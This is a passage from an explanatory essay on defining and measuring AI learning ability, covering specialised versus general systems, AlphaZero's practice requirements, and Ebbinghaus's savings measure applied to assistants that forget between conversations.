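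They prefer specialised systems because, according to the "no free lunch" theorem, no single learning method works best on every problem, and because a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more. They would therefore accept a system that becomes excellent at whatever it needs to do next, like Sutskever's 15-year-old who chooses medicine.

This proposal doesn't settle which tasks are important, or whether to measure learning speed by hours or by amount of practice. AlphaZero learned chess in fewer hours than any human, but it needed far more practice. The proposal also sets a very high bar. An assistant that could learn every office job as well as an average clerk wouldn't meet it, although it would satisfy most definitions of AGI.

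Speed alone would also miss the problem that Patel complained about. Two assistants might each learn the firm's codes from forty invoices, and only one of them might still know the codes on Monday. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to measure this in the 1880s, when he memorised lists of syllables and later timed how long he needed to learn them again. The proportion of effort saved is

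savings = 1 − (effort to relearn ÷ effort to learn)

If the trainee needs forty invoices to learn the task and four to relearn it after a month's holiday, her savings are 90%. A model that starts each conversation afresh needs forty every time, so its savings are zero. With a good file of notes, it might need none and score 100%. The measure works whether the lesson is stored in a brain, a file or a set of weights, but if the clerk has to find the notes and paste them in, her work counts as part of the effort to relearn.
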